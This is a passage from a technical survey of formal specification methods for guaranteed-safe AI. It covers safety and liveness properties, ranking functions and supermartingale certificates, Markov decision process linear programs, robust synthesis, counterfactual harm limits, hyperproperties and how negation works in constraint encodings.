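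The requirement "p at least every 10 steps" can be written as one finite inequality for each t, p_t + ... + p_{t+9} ≥ 1. It is a safety property, since no later step can make up for ten in a row without p. It is also stronger than G F p. A run with p at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies G F p, but it has no p from step 17 to step 31. The same run violates the requirement for any larger number in place of 10, because the intervals between occurrences of p grow without bound.

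In random systems, one of the two requirements can hold with probability 1 while the other has probability 0. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, heads comes up infinitely often with probability 1. But ten tails in a row will also eventually occur with probability 1, so the probability that every ten successive tosses include a head is 0.

"Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. Once the answer has a deadline, it behaves much like a safety property. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, attributes this shift to the passage of time, since the clock will reach the deadline whatever the system does. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, every STL formula whose windows are all bounded is a safety property, because the verdict is final once the run reaches the formula's horizon.

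### Loops and terminal sets

Finitely many constraints can still guarantee a property of an infinite run if they enforce something stronger than that property. One way is to plan a run that ends in a loop. Raman and colleagues add binary variables l_1, ..., l_N, exactly one of which equals 1, and big-M constraints that force x_N = x_{j−1} if l_j = 1. The system can then repeat the states x_j, ..., x_N forever, and G F p holds if p holds somewhere in the loop. If the system has finitely many states and some run satisfies the formula, then a looping run does too, although the planner still has to find a large enough N. If the system has infinitely many states, the only runs that satisfy the formula may never return exactly to an earlier state, and the method misses them.

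A second way is to make the plan end in a terminal set, a set of states in which the system can stay forever. Consider a vehicle with position x and speed v, where x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t and the speed can change by at most 1 per step. It must never pass x = 10. If it starts from x = 0 at speed 2 and holds that speed, it reaches x = 10 at step 5. This plan satisfies all the constraints up to horizon 5, but the speed at step 5 is still at least 1, so the vehicle passes the limit at step 6. Adding the linear constraint v_5 = 0 excludes this plan. The vehicle then has to brake earlier, for example with positions 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, and it can stay at 9 forever. The states with v = 0 and x ≤ 10 form the terminal set, and six steps of constraints guarantee x ≤ 10 at every future step.

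If p holds throughout the terminal set, the plan also guarantees that p happens again and again. Otherwise, repeated planning can postpone p for ever. Many controllers execute only the first step of each plan and then compute a new one. If each plan only has to include p within the next 10 steps, every plan can schedule p for its last step, which the controller never reaches. To prevent this, every new plan has to be closer to p than the one before, which requires a measure of the remaining distance.

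### Ranking functions

A ranking function, as defined in Bagnara and Mesnard's *Eventual Linear Ranking Functions* (2013), assigns a number to each state. As long as the process continues, the number is at least 0 and each step lowers it by at least 1, so the process must end. If linear inequalities describe a single step, a linear program can find a linear ranking function whenever one exists.

Suppose that the robot's charger is the region x ≤ 0 and that the robot moves 1 unit towards it at each step. Passers-by may push it back by some amount d ≥ 0 per step, and all the pushes still to come add up to at most b. One step then changes x and b to

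x' = x − 1 + d and b' = b − d, where x ≥ 0, d ≥ 0 and b − d ≥ 0.

The condition x ≥ 0 covers every robot that has not yet arrived. The distance x is not a ranking function by itself, since a push can increase it. Try ρ = αx + βb, with α and β unknown. Since ρ has to fall by at least 1 and must not be negative, we need

(α − 1) + (β − α)d ≥ 0 and αx + βb ≥ 0

for all x, b and d that satisfy the three conditions. That is infinitely many cases, but a classical result, Farkas' lemma, reduces them to a few equations. If a list of linear inequalities has a solution, another linear inequality follows from it exactly when one can obtain it by adding up non-negative multiples of the listed ones and a non-negative constant. For the decrease, there must be numbers λ_0, λ_1, λ_2, λ_3 ≥ 0 such that

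(α − 1) + (β − α)d = λ_0 + λ_1 x + λ_2 d + λ_3(b − d).

Comparing the coefficients on both sides gives λ_1 = 0, λ_3 = 0, β − α = λ_2 and α − 1 = λ_0, so α ≥ 1 and β ≥ α. For the other inequality,

αx + βb = μ_0 + μ_1 x + μ_2 d + μ_3(b − d)

gives μ_0 = 0, μ_1 = α and μ_2 = μ_3 = β, so α and β must not be negative. All these conditions are linear in α, β and the multipliers, so together they form a linear program. Minimising α + β gives α = β = 1, and the ranking function is x + b.

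Starting from x = 6 and b = 4, the robot therefore arrives within 10 steps, no matter when the pushes come. If someone pushes it back by 3 in the second step, x rises from 5 to 7, but x + b still falls from 9 to 8.

The linear program has no variables for time steps, so it is the same whether the robot starts 6 units from the charger or 6 million. A constraint set for the trajectory would grow with the distance. Here the linear constraints are conditions on the certificate used in the proof, rather than on the trajectory. Proving "p happens again and again" with the same method requires a function that decreases while p is false and may increase whenever p happens.

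Ben-Amram and Genaim (2012), in *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops*, note that several groups independently discovered the linear-programming method. It finds a linear ranking function whenever one exists if the variables can take fractional values, but it can miss one if they must be whole numbers. In one example, a program replaces x with (2x + 1)/5, rounded down, while 4x ≥ y and y ≥ 1. The program always stops, but its linear description also allows x = 1/4 and y = 1, where the process can stay forever. Ben-Amram and Genaim prove that deciding whether a linear ranking function exists is coNP-complete for whole numbers, so it is as hard as showing that a set of constraints with binary variables has no solution.

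Some processes that always end have no linear ranking function. Bagnara and Mesnard consider a loop that runs while x ≥ 0, with x' ≤ x + y and y' ≤ y − 1. While y is positive, x can grow. But y falls at every step, and once it is −1 or less, x is a ranking function. Their method searches for such a threshold and the function together. The conditions are not linear, because they include the product of the threshold and an unknown multiplier, but splitting them into cases gives four linear systems. A suitable function exists if any of the four has a solution.

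Other processes always end, but with no fixed limit on the number of steps. In an example by Ben-Amram and Genaim, each step either lowers x_1 by 1 and gives x_2 an arbitrary value, or lowers x_2 by 1 and leaves x_1 alone. The process ends when either number is negative. Starting from x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0, it always ends, but x_2 can become arbitrarily large on the way, so the number of steps has no limit. No linear ranking function exists for this process, because its starting value would give such a limit. The pair (x_1, x_2) is still a certificate of termination, because every step lowers it in dictionary order.

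### Supermartingales for random systems

Now suppose that at each step the robot moves 1 unit towards the charger with probability 3/4 and 1 unit away with probability 1/4. It may move away many times in a row, but its distance falls by half a unit per step on average. The distance is therefore a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never greater than its present value. If a supermartingale cannot be negative and falls by a fixed amount on average at each step until the robot arrives, the robot arrives with probability 1. From x = 6 it takes 12 steps on average, but no number of steps guarantees arrival.

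*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) extends this method to all of LTL and, more generally, to ω-regular properties, which are those that a finite automaton can check on infinite runs. The extended method translates the requirement into an automaton with a list of pairs (A, B) of sets of states. A run satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. For G F p, A contains all states and B contains those where p holds. The certificate for a pair is a nonnegative function V of the state. On average, V falls by at least a fixed amount from states in A but not in B, rises by at most a fixed amount from states in B, and does not rise from any other state. If a run kept visiting A but stopped visiting B, V would have to keep falling on average, with no rises to offset the falls.

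For example, suppose x counts up through 1, 2, 3 and so on, and must be even infinitely often. The function V = 0 for even x and V = 1 for odd x works, because it falls after every odd number and is allowed to rise after every even one. In the paper's full example, the process can also move through the odd negative numbers, where V never falls. The proof therefore needs an invariant, a set that contains the starting state and that the system never leaves, in this case x > 0. The invariant plays a role similar to a terminal set.

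Here too, a linear program can find a piecewise linear V if the expected next state is a piecewise linear function of the present one and the user supplies a polyhedron as the invariant. If the search also covers a controller, the constraints become quadratic because they contain products of unknowns. Abate and colleagues' prototype searches for the controller, the invariant and V together with a single call to a general-purpose solver, and they demonstrate it on small systems.

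Such a V does not always exist, even for a requirement that holds with probability 1. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, give the example of a casino that lends money. A gambler wins or loses 1 dollar on each toss of a coin. The coin is fair while the gambler is solvent, but the chance of winning is slightly lower, say 45%, while the gambler is in debt. With probability 1, the gambler ends up in debt for ever. But a solvent gambler takes infinitely long on average to fall into debt, because a fair coin allows very long lucky stretches. If V fell by a fixed amount on average at every solvent step, and never rose on average, the expected number of solvent steps would be finite, so no such V exists here.

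They split the proof. For each pair (A, B), they look for a region J outside A from which the chance of ever returning to A is below a fixed number less than 1. They then only need to prove that the system always reaches B or J again with probability 1. In the casino example, J is the region where the gambler is in debt. The chance of getting out of debt is at most 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, each time, so the chance of doing so 20 times is less than 2%, and the chance of doing so infinitely often is 0. To prove a lower bound below 1 on the probability that a requirement holds, they add a region I and use the probability that the system never leaves I as the bound. Every ω-regular property thus reduces to questions about staying in a region and reaching one, much as in Alpern and Schneider's theorem.

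For random systems with countably many states, this gives the first certificates with ordinary numbers as values that exist whenever the requirement holds with probability 1. For other probabilities, the provable bound can be made arbitrarily close to the true probability. The theorem guarantees that a certificate exists, but a search may still fail to find it. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) gives another complete method, whose certificates have probability distributions as values. Abate and Ichtchenko consider such certificates hard to construct automatically.

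ARIA has funded several parts of this research through Safeguarded AI, including Giacobbe's project "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic" and the work of Abate and Ichtchenko. It also partly funded *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025), which introduced lower and upper bounds on the probability of an LTL property. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) obtains lower bounds in a similar way, combining a safety part and a liveness part in one certificate.

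Finding certificates for larger systems is the main practical obstacle. In experiments in *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026), searches succeeded substantially more often once V no longer had to be non-negative everywhere. Neural networks can already learn certificates for simpler goals, such as reaching one region while avoiding another. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) reports that no method yet learns certificates for ω-regular properties from data, and proposes using reinforcement learning to do so.

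### Deadlines in guaranteed-safe AI

Since Dalrymple and colleagues do not use "safety" in the formal sense, their safety specifications may include liveness properties. Some of their examples require progress, such as a household robot that cleans rooms and brings people things. Without such a requirement, an idle system can meet the specification. In *Liveness*, a session of his tutorial on the specification language TLA+, Lamport points out that an algorithm trivially keeps two processes from entering a critical section together if it never lets any process in. The sample specification in Ammann's 2026 thesis limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, so a system that does nothing meets it automatically.

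Preventing harm can require action. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI hardware with a remote-operated kill switch as an early application. "The hardware eventually stops" would be a poor specification, because hardware that stopped after a thousand years would satisfy it. The specification needs a deadline, as do specifications for alarms, brakes and insulin pumps.

Deadlines also let a monitor report a failure as soon as the deadline passes. A monitor can never report that a system has violated a liveness property, because the good event might still happen. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. A system has completed "bring the medicine within ten minutes" once the medicine arrives, but it can never complete "p again and again".

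Errors in the world model are another argument for finite horizons. In an example by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second, this bound is 0.92 after a day, 0.55 after a week and 0.07 after 30 days. For an endless run the bound is 0, so it cannot guarantee that something holds "always" or happens "again and again".

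The bound is pessimistic, however, because it treats every modelling error as a failure, and a liveness property can survive errors. Suppose that from every state the system can reach, including after an error, p occurs within 10 steps as long as the model is right during those steps. If the error rate stays below ε regardless of what happened before, each block of 10 steps contains p with probability at least (1 − ε)^10, which is 0.99999 when ε is one in a million. Over an endless run, p then occurs infinitely often with probability 1, although a single error may break "p at least every 10 steps". This only works if errors never leave the system in a state from which it cannot recover, such as a robot that has fallen down the stairs and may be unable to reach its charger again.

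The main difficulty with deadlines is choosing the number. The robot with the ranking function x + b needs up to 10 steps from one starting point and up to 10 million from another, so a deadline that covers both is useless for the nearer one. The robot that moves at random has no deadline it is certain to meet. Deadlines also depend on hardware speed, so an engineer who installs a slower component may have to revise them, while an "eventually" requirement stays the same. Once a deadline is missed, the formula is false whatever happens next, so it gives a planner no reason to finish the task late.

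Engineers can avoid much of this by attaching a probability to the deadline. If, from every state the system reaches, p follows within 10 steps with probability at least 0.99999, then p happens infinitely often with probability 1. PCTL can state this condition, and for a system with finitely many states, linear programming can compute the probabilities. For guaranteed-safe AI, this condition is usually a better specification than G F p, because it limits the wait and still allows for rare failures. It does not specify what the system should do after missing a deadline, so a separate requirement that delivery eventually happens is still useful for the robot that is late with the medicine.

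## Specifications about probability and a responding environment

The encodings described so far let a solver choose one trajectory that satisfies a formula, which is enough if the controller determines everything that happens. In a partly random world, the controller chooses only its own actions, and the same actions can lead to many trajectories. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also accept a guarantee that bounds the probability of harm over all those trajectories.

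### A process with choices and chances

The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and, for each action, a probability distribution over the next state. A strategy chooses the action at each step. The choice may depend on the whole history so far and may be random.

Suppose a robot carries medicine along a corridor. It can be in the corridor, at the patient's bed or in a crash, and the last two states are final. In the corridor it can drive fast or slowly at each step:

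| Action | Delivers | Crashes | Stays in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| slow | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Researchers proposed probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) first for purely random processes and then for MDPs. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) says they did so partly to verify the performance and reliability of computer networks. A PCTL formula combines facts about the current state with the operator P, as in P≤0.25[F crash], which holds in a state if, whatever the strategy, the probability of eventually crashing from there is at most 0.25. The brackets contain one temporal operator, which is "next", "until" (with or without a step limit), or one defined from them, such as F.

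P operators can be nested. For example, P≥1[G P≥0.99[F≤10 charger]] requires that from every state the robot reaches, it gets to the charger within 10 steps with probability at least 0.99. The property language of the model checker PRISM, described in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021), also allows any LTL formula inside the brackets.

### The best strategy as a linear program

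Let v be the highest probability of delivery that any strategy can achieve from the corridor. Driving fast once and then continuing as well as possible gives 0.6 + 0.2v, and driving slowly once gives 0.2 + 0.75v. Since v is the best possible value, it is at least as large as both:

v ≥ 0.6 + 0.2v and v ≥ 0.2 + 0.75v.

The two inequalities simplify to v ≥ 0.75 and v ≥ 0.8. The smallest v that satisfies both is 0.8, which the robot achieves by always driving slowly. The linear program for a larger MDP has one non-negative variable per state, one inequality for each action in each state, and no binary variables. It minimises the sum of the variables. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) reports that solving MDPs is P-complete, so it is as hard to speed up with parallel computers as linear programming.

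The binary variables are no longer needed because a robot can choose between strategies at random. If it tosses a fair coin to pick one of two strategies, its probability of success is halfway between theirs. The set of achievable probabilities is therefore convex. The set of satisfying trajectories may not be, since the average of two trajectories that satisfy the charger formula can violate it, as shown at the start.

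The same inequalities also provide certificates. For the crash probability h, they are h ≥ 0.2 + 0.2h and h ≥ 0.05 + 0.75h, and every non-negative solution is an upper bound. With h = 0.3, the right-hand sides are 0.26 and 0.275, so both inequalities hold and no strategy crashes with probability above 0.3. The true maximum is 0.25. The bound covers any controller whose only actions are driving fast and driving slowly, including a neural network, even if nobody can interpret it.

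In practice, model checkers rarely solve the linear program. PRISM and Storm use value iteration by default, according to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018). This method starts with h = 0 and repeatedly replaces h with the larger right-hand side, which gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on. All these values are below 0.25, so stopping early understates the probability of harm. To bound the error, the paper also computes the probability that the outcome is still undecided after k steps. If the robot always drives fast, that probability is 0.008 after three steps, so the crash probability lies between 0.248 and 0.256.

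### Requirements that depend on the past

A linear program of this kind has one variable per state, so it cannot tell apart two histories that end in the same state. Many temporal requirements depend on exactly that difference. Suppose a robot in a hall can go to a registration desk or open a door, and it must register before it opens the door:

(¬door U desk) ∧ F door.

Each trip to the desk ends in a breakdown with probability 0.1. Otherwise the robot registers and returns to the hall. Opening the door ends the run. In the hall, the right action depends on whether the robot has registered, which cannot be determined from its position. A strategy based on position alone must use the same probabilities on every visit to the hall. The best such strategy goes to the desk with probability 0.76 and meets the requirement in only 52% of runs, because it often returns to the desk after the robot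 has already registered. A robot that remembers whether it has registered succeeds in 90% of runs.

Model checkers add this memory by translating the LTL formula into a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each event. They then combine it with the MDP into a joint process, where each state pairs an MDP state with an automaton state. The hall therefore appears once as "hall, not registered" and once as "hall, registered". If v_0 and v_1 are the success probabilities in these two states, the constraints of the linear program are v_0 ≥ 0.9v_1, v_1 ≥ 1 and v_1 ≥ 0.9v_1. The smallest solution is v_1 = 1 and v_0 = 0.9.

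Requirements on infinite runs, such as G F p, need an extra step. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe searching the joint process for groups of states in which some strategy can remain forever. The groups that allow the requirement to be met become targets, and the linear program maximises the probability of reaching them.

The automaton shows which facts about the past matter, which the linear program cannot do because it takes the list of states as given. A modeller can add the bit "registered" by hand, like the running totals and clocks of earlier sections, but has to find the right bits and show that they are enough. The translation from LTL does both automatically.

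A deterministic automaton for an LTL formula can be very large. Suppose a run lists codes of n bits each, then a marker, then one more code that must match an earlier one. An LTL formula can compare the codes bit by bit, with a length proportional to n². A deterministic automaton has to remember which of the 2^n possible codes have appeared, so it must distinguish 2^(2^n) possible sets. That is 256 sets for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. A trajectory encoding avoids this because the whole run is available at once, and a few binary variables can select the matching code. But a strategy in a random environment has to act before the run is complete.

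Checking an MDP against a single LTL formula is 2EXPTIME-complete, an earlier result recalled in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008). The worst-case running time is therefore doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and no better translation to automata can avoid this. The running time is only polynomial in the size of the MDP, which is typically far larger than the formula. If the formula does not nest temporal operators, no automaton is necessary, and the running time grows only linearly with the formula's length.

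### Several requirements at once

Etessami and colleagues handle several requirements with a second linear program, whose variables are expected visit frequencies. For the medicine robot, let y_f and y_s be the expected number of steps in which it drives fast and slowly. The robot starts in the corridor once and returns whenever it stays there, so

y_f + y_s = 1 + 0.2y_f + 0.75y_s.

The probability of delivery is 0.6y_f + 0.2y_s, the probability of a crash is 0.2y_f + 0.05y_s, and the expected duration is y_f + y_s. All three are linear, so a limit on any of them is one more linear inequality.

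Always driving slowly takes 4 steps on average, and always driving fast takes 1.25. If the average may be at most 2, the best solution has frequencies y_f = 10/11 and y_s = 12/11, with a delivery probability of about 0.764. Dividing each frequency by their total gives a strategy of driving fast with probability 5/11 at each step. We solve for the frequencies first because, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), no linear program is known that uses the strategy's probabilities as variables.

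In an example by Etessami and colleagues, one action reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2, another reaches only target 2, with probability 0.8, and a third reaches each with probability 0.5. No single action reaches target 1 with probability 0.52 and target 2 with probability 0.4, but choosing the first action with probability 0.2 and the third with probability 0.8 gives exactly these probabilities. They prove that if the targets are final states, the linear program has a solution whenever any strategy, even one with unlimited memory, meets all the requirements. For several LTL requirements, they first combine the MDP with one automaton per requirement.

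An "or" between requirements brings the choices back. Etessami and colleagues turn any combination of "and", "or" and "not" into a list of separate problems, each solvable with one linear program, but the list can be exponentially long. Choices also return if a medical robot's operator forbids it to act randomly. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, prove that several simple questions about whether two probabilities can be equal become NP-hard if the strategy may use neither randomness nor memory.

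PCTL cannot express some of these linear limits. Suppose a process moves once, to a minor accident with probability a, to a serious accident with probability b, or otherwise to safety, and then stays there. A specification that weights serious accidents ten times as heavily requires a + 10b ≤ 0.01. In this process, the probability of any event that PCTL can describe is the total probability of some of the three outcomes, so each P operator compares a, b or a + b with a constant. The pairs (a, b) that satisfy a formula therefore form a region whose edges are horizontal, vertical or have slope −1. The line a + 10b = 0.01 has slope −1/10, so no PCTL formula can express the limit, however deeply it nests P. PCTL cannot express a ≤ b for the same reason. The limit a + 10b ≤ 0.01 is the probabilistic version of the budget x_0 + x_1 ≤ 1, which STL cannot express.

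The two example languages that Dalrymple and colleagues give thus have different strengths. Linear inequalities on reachability probabilities can trade one risk against another. A single PCTL formula can impose a requirement on every state the system reaches, which would otherwise take a separate inequality for each state.

### An environment that reacts

Probabilities are the wrong model for an opponent or for disturbances of unknown frequency. The usual trajectory encoding doesn't work either. For example, suppose every request must get an answer within two steps. If the requests are variables in the encoding, the solver can satisfy the formula by choosing a run without requests.

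The specification should instead require that for every disturbance there is a response that works, which is weaker than requiring one response that works for every disturbance. A guard who first sees which of two doors a visitor chooses can meet the visitor there, but a guard who must choose first may pick the wrong door. With several steps, "for every" and "there is" alternate, since each response may depend on the disturbances so far but not on later ones.

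With one yes/no disturbance at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 possible sequences. A complete plan needs a response at each step to every possible history of disturbances, which makes 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024 = 2,046 responses instead of ten. With twenty steps, there are more than a million sequences. Operations researchers call this kind of planning multi-stage robust optimisation, and they usually avoid listing every response by restricting the form the responses can take.

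Sessa and colleagues do this for LTL by searching only among functions from past disturbances to control inputs that have a fixed form and adjustable coefficients. If each control input is a constant plus a weighted sum of the disturbances so far, a ten-step plan has 65 coefficients. This restriction can exclude every valid plan. For example, no rule of this form can turn a lamp on when exactly one of two switches is up and off otherwise. A rule that correctly gives 0 when neither switch is up and 1 when only one is up will give 2 when both are up, but the correct value is 0.

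The formula also needs separate binary variables for each disturbance sequence, because different sequences may satisfy it in different ways. Sessa and colleagues therefore impose the constraints only on sampled sequences, for example from historical data. This guarantees that the requirement holds with at least a certain probability, though not for every disturbance. More samples strengthen the guarantee.

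LTL synthesis treats the problem as a game between the system and its environment, played on the states of a deterministic automaton. Sequences that lead to the same automaton state share the same future, so the game needs to consider them only once. For the rule "answer each request at the next step", the automaton only tracks whether a request is pending and whether the rule has already failed. It has three states however long the run is, while the tree of possible request sequences over 1,000 steps has 2^1000 branches.

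In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner published a synthesis algorithm whose running time is doubly exponential in the length of the temporal-logic formula. Synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so some formulas need that much time. Robust optimisation with yes/no disturbances and responses is PSPACE-complete in the size of the written-out constraints, because linear inequalities can express the clauses of any logical formula in which "for every" and "there is" alternate. A computer can work through the tree of disturbances and responses one branch at a time, which takes little memory but exponential time.

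PSPACE problems are provably easier than the hardest problems in 2EXPTIME, but the two bounds apply to different inputs, because the constraints list every step while an LTL formula without deadlines does not include the horizon. For a complicated rule over ten steps, searching the tree of 1,024 branches takes less computation, while for a simple rule over a long or unlimited run, building the automaton takes less. A modeller who notices that only "pending" matters can solve the constrained problem step by step with the same few states, but LTL synthesis finds those states without that insight.

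Some problems involve both chance and an opponent, such as defending a computer network against an attacker. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that model checkers treat these problems as stochastic games. The linear program above does not work for these games because the value in a state must be the largest over the system's options but the smallest over the opponent's, and minimising the sum of the variables enforces only the maximum.

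### No worse than doing nothing

Ammann's 2026 thesis includes a limit on harm relative to doing nothing. This limit can mean two things, which place very different requirements on the world model.

A limit on how much an AI may raise the chance of harm can compare two overall probabilities, the chance of harm under the AI's strategy and the chance if it does nothing. Suppose the world model gives a 1% chance of harm if the AI does nothing, and the AI may raise this by at most 0.01 percentage points. Doing nothing is a fixed strategy, so the chance of harm under it is a fixed number, and the PCTL formula P≤0.0101[F harm] expresses the limit. If the model changes, somebody has to recompute 0.0101. A linear inequality can keep both probabilities as variables, so it remains correct when the model changes.

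The other meaning, which Safeguarded AI's original thesis used, counts only people whom the AI harms and who would otherwise have been unharmed. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% whether or not the AI acts. The same people might be harmed either way, or different people might. Let p be the share harmed in both cases, q the share harmed only if the AI acts, and r the share harmed only if it does nothing. Then p + q = 0.01 and p + r = 0.01. These two probabilities don't determine q, which can be anywhere from 0 to 0.01, and 0.01 is a hundred times the limit of one in ten thousand.

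In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) write this kind of uncertainty for MDPs as a linear program with one variable for every function that assigns a next state to each state-action pair. With 2 actions, there are 3^6 = 729 such functions for 3 states and 10^20 for 10 states.

Even an exact solution may be uninformative. In one example, a system moves from state 0 to state 1, and the question is where it would have gone from state 1 instead. The MDP gives a 0.6 probability of moving from state 1 to state 2, but the linear program allows any counterfactual probability from 0 to 1. Two further assumptions narrow the range to 0.6. The first is that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual case, nor make a possible outcome that did not occur more likely. The second is that the outcome changes only if some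 alternative has become relatively more likely. These assumptions also give closed-form formulas that replace the enormous linear program.

Temporal logic makes such requirements easier to write but does not resolve the uncertainty. Kazemi and Paoletti's *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) adds to PCTL an operator for the probability that a formula would hold if some change had been made a given number of steps ago. An engineer can use it to ask whether a robot that has just hit an obstacle would have avoided it if another controller had taken over five steps earlier. Evaluating the formula requires assuming a particular causal model, and the paper uses the Gumbel-max model. In the example by Lally and colleagues, this model gives a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.6, so whether a limit of 0.62 is met depends on the assumption. Finkbeiner and Siber's *Counterfactuals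 Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) avoids probabilities and follows the philosopher David Lewis. Its logic judges a counterfactual by the runs most similar to the actual one, so the user has to define similarity.

Errors in the estimated probabilities add to the problem. In a sepsis example from *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), a different dose might have saved a patient according to the best estimate, but not according to other models that fit the same data. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti therefore compute bounds that hold for every transition probability within given intervals and every causal model consistent with their assumptions.

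For guaranteed-safe AI, this demands more of the world model than of the specification language. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that uses a causal model, whose equations determine what would have happened after a different action. But their formal definition of a world model contains only sets of probability distributions over the next state and observation. With such a model, a verifier can at best prove a bound for the worst causal model that fits it. In the example above, that bound is the AI's entire 1% chance of harm.

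### Properties of several runs

A program that handles a secret should produce the same output whatever the secret is. This is a hyperproperty, a property of a set of runs rather than of each run separately. No LTL formula can express it. Suppose two programs handle a one-bit secret, and one always outputs 0 while the other always outputs 1. Neither reveals the secret, so a correct formula would have to hold on all their runs. Together, those runs include every combination of secret and output, so the formula would also hold on all runs of a program that outputs the secret.

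Linear constraints can easily check whether a program leaks a secret within a fixed horizon. The modeller writes the program's constraints twice, with separate variables, and asks the solver for two runs with different secrets and different outputs. If no solution exists, the program does not leak within that horizon. Temporal logic can use the same method, called self-composition. The model then contains two copies of the program, and "always, the outputs are equal" is an ordinary temporal-logic formula. But the combined model can be much larger, since a program with a million states has a trillion pairs of states.

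Specifications that compare probabilities can often be checked without copying the model. Gerlach and colleagues let a specification compare weighted sums of the probabilities of temporal events, such as reaching a state eventually or again and again. Temporal operators describe the events, and linear inequalities compare their probabilities. Once the strategies are chosen, each probability can be calculated separately on the original model.

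They apply this to John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin toss from a biased coin, which is to toss twice, take the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. If the bias can change between tosses, say with the probability of heads always between 0.59 and 0.61, the method is no longer exactly fair. Their algorithm gives a reward of 1 for one outcome and −1 for the other and finds the strategy with the largest expected total. It confirms that the probabilities of the two outcomes can differ, but never by more than 0.1. This case is small enough to solve by hand. The worst strategy makes heads as likely as possible on the first toss and as unlikely as possible on the second, which gives a difference of about 0.042.

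In another example, an ordinary specification misses an error. Processes in a ring randomly pass tokens to their neighbours, and tokens that meet merge, until only one is left. The usual requirement, that this happens with probability 1, still holds if one broken process never passes a token on and so keeps the last token forever. Gerlach and colleagues instead require each process to be as likely as its neighbour to hold a token infinitely often, which the broken ring violates.

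Many of these comparisons take polynomial time, but combining many target sets takes much more computation because the strategy may have to remember which targets it has already visited. With m targets, there are up to 2^m possibilities. More general logics for probabilistic hyperproperties, such as HyperPCTL, can also relate runs step by step, but no algorithm can decide in general whether an MDP satisfies their formulas.

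## Combining specifications

Engineers usually write a large specification as small requirements and then combine them. They may build one requirement out of smaller ones with "and", "or" and "not", or they may work out what a whole system guarantees from what each component guarantees, often because different teams build the components. In both tasks, formulas and constraint sets differ most in how they handle "not".

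### Building one requirement from smaller ones

Since a trajectory meets a constraint set if some choice of the auxiliary variables works, the operations compare as follows:

| Operation | Formula | Constraint set |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A ∧ B | join the two lists |
| A or B | A ∨ B | add a binary and a big-M term in each inequality |
| A nested in another requirement | write A inside the operator | copy A's constraints for each time step, each copy with its own switch |
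| not A | ¬A | show that every choice of the auxiliary variables fails |

Software can do all the work for "and", "or" and nesting. The work is routine, but a modeller doing it by hand can make mistakes. If two lists both use the name z_1, for instance, the modeller has to rename one of them. Otherwise the solver must find a single value that suits both.

Negation is harder, and verification depends on it. To prove that a system meets a specification, a solver typically searches for a run of the system that violates the specification. To prove that A implies B, it searches for a run that satisfies A but not B. Both searches need constraints for a negated requirement.

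Consider a short version of the robot's formula, (x ≤ 2) U[0,1] (x ≤ 0). The robot must be at the charger at step 0, or be there at step 1 after keeping x_0 ≤ 2. If x stays between −10 and 10, one binary w is enough:

x_0 ≤ 10(1 − w), x_0 ≤ 2 + 8w and x_1 ≤ 10w.

With w = 1 these reduce to x_0 ≤ 0, and with w = 0 to x_0 ≤ 2 and x_1 ≤ 0.

Suppose a modeller tries to negate this by asking the solver for a trajectory and a w that break at least one inequality. The solver can return the trajectory 1, 0 with w = 1, which breaks x_0 ≤ 0. But this trajectory meets the requirement, because w = 0 satisfies all three inequalities. A true violation has to break an inequality for w = 1 and also one for w = 0, which gives

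x_0 > 0, and (x_0 > 2 or x_1 > 0).

With k binary variables, there can be 2^k cases to rule out. For the 166 binaries in Kurtz and Lin's 50-step benchmark, that is about 10^50 cases.

The older encoding, with a binary for every predicate, avoids the problem by fixing each auxiliary variable in both directions. With c_t and p_t again standing for x_t ≤ 0 and x_t ≤ 2, let v be "p_0 and c_1", and let u be "c_0 or v". The constraint u = 1 imposes the formula, and u = 0 imposes its negation. On the trajectory 1, 0 the inequalities force v = 1 and u = 1, so u = 0 has no solution. On 1, 1 they force v = 0 and u = 0. Each trajectory allows only one choice of the auxiliary variables, so some choice gives u = 0 exactly when no choice gives u = 1. This encoding needs three binaries instead of one, plus the usual small gap at each threshold.

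Someone who still has the formula can also negate it and translate it again, but this can make the problem harder to solve. For example, "always x ≤ 2" over steps 0 to 50 takes 51 inequalities and no binary variables, while its negation is an "or" with 51 options, one for each step at which x could exceed 2.

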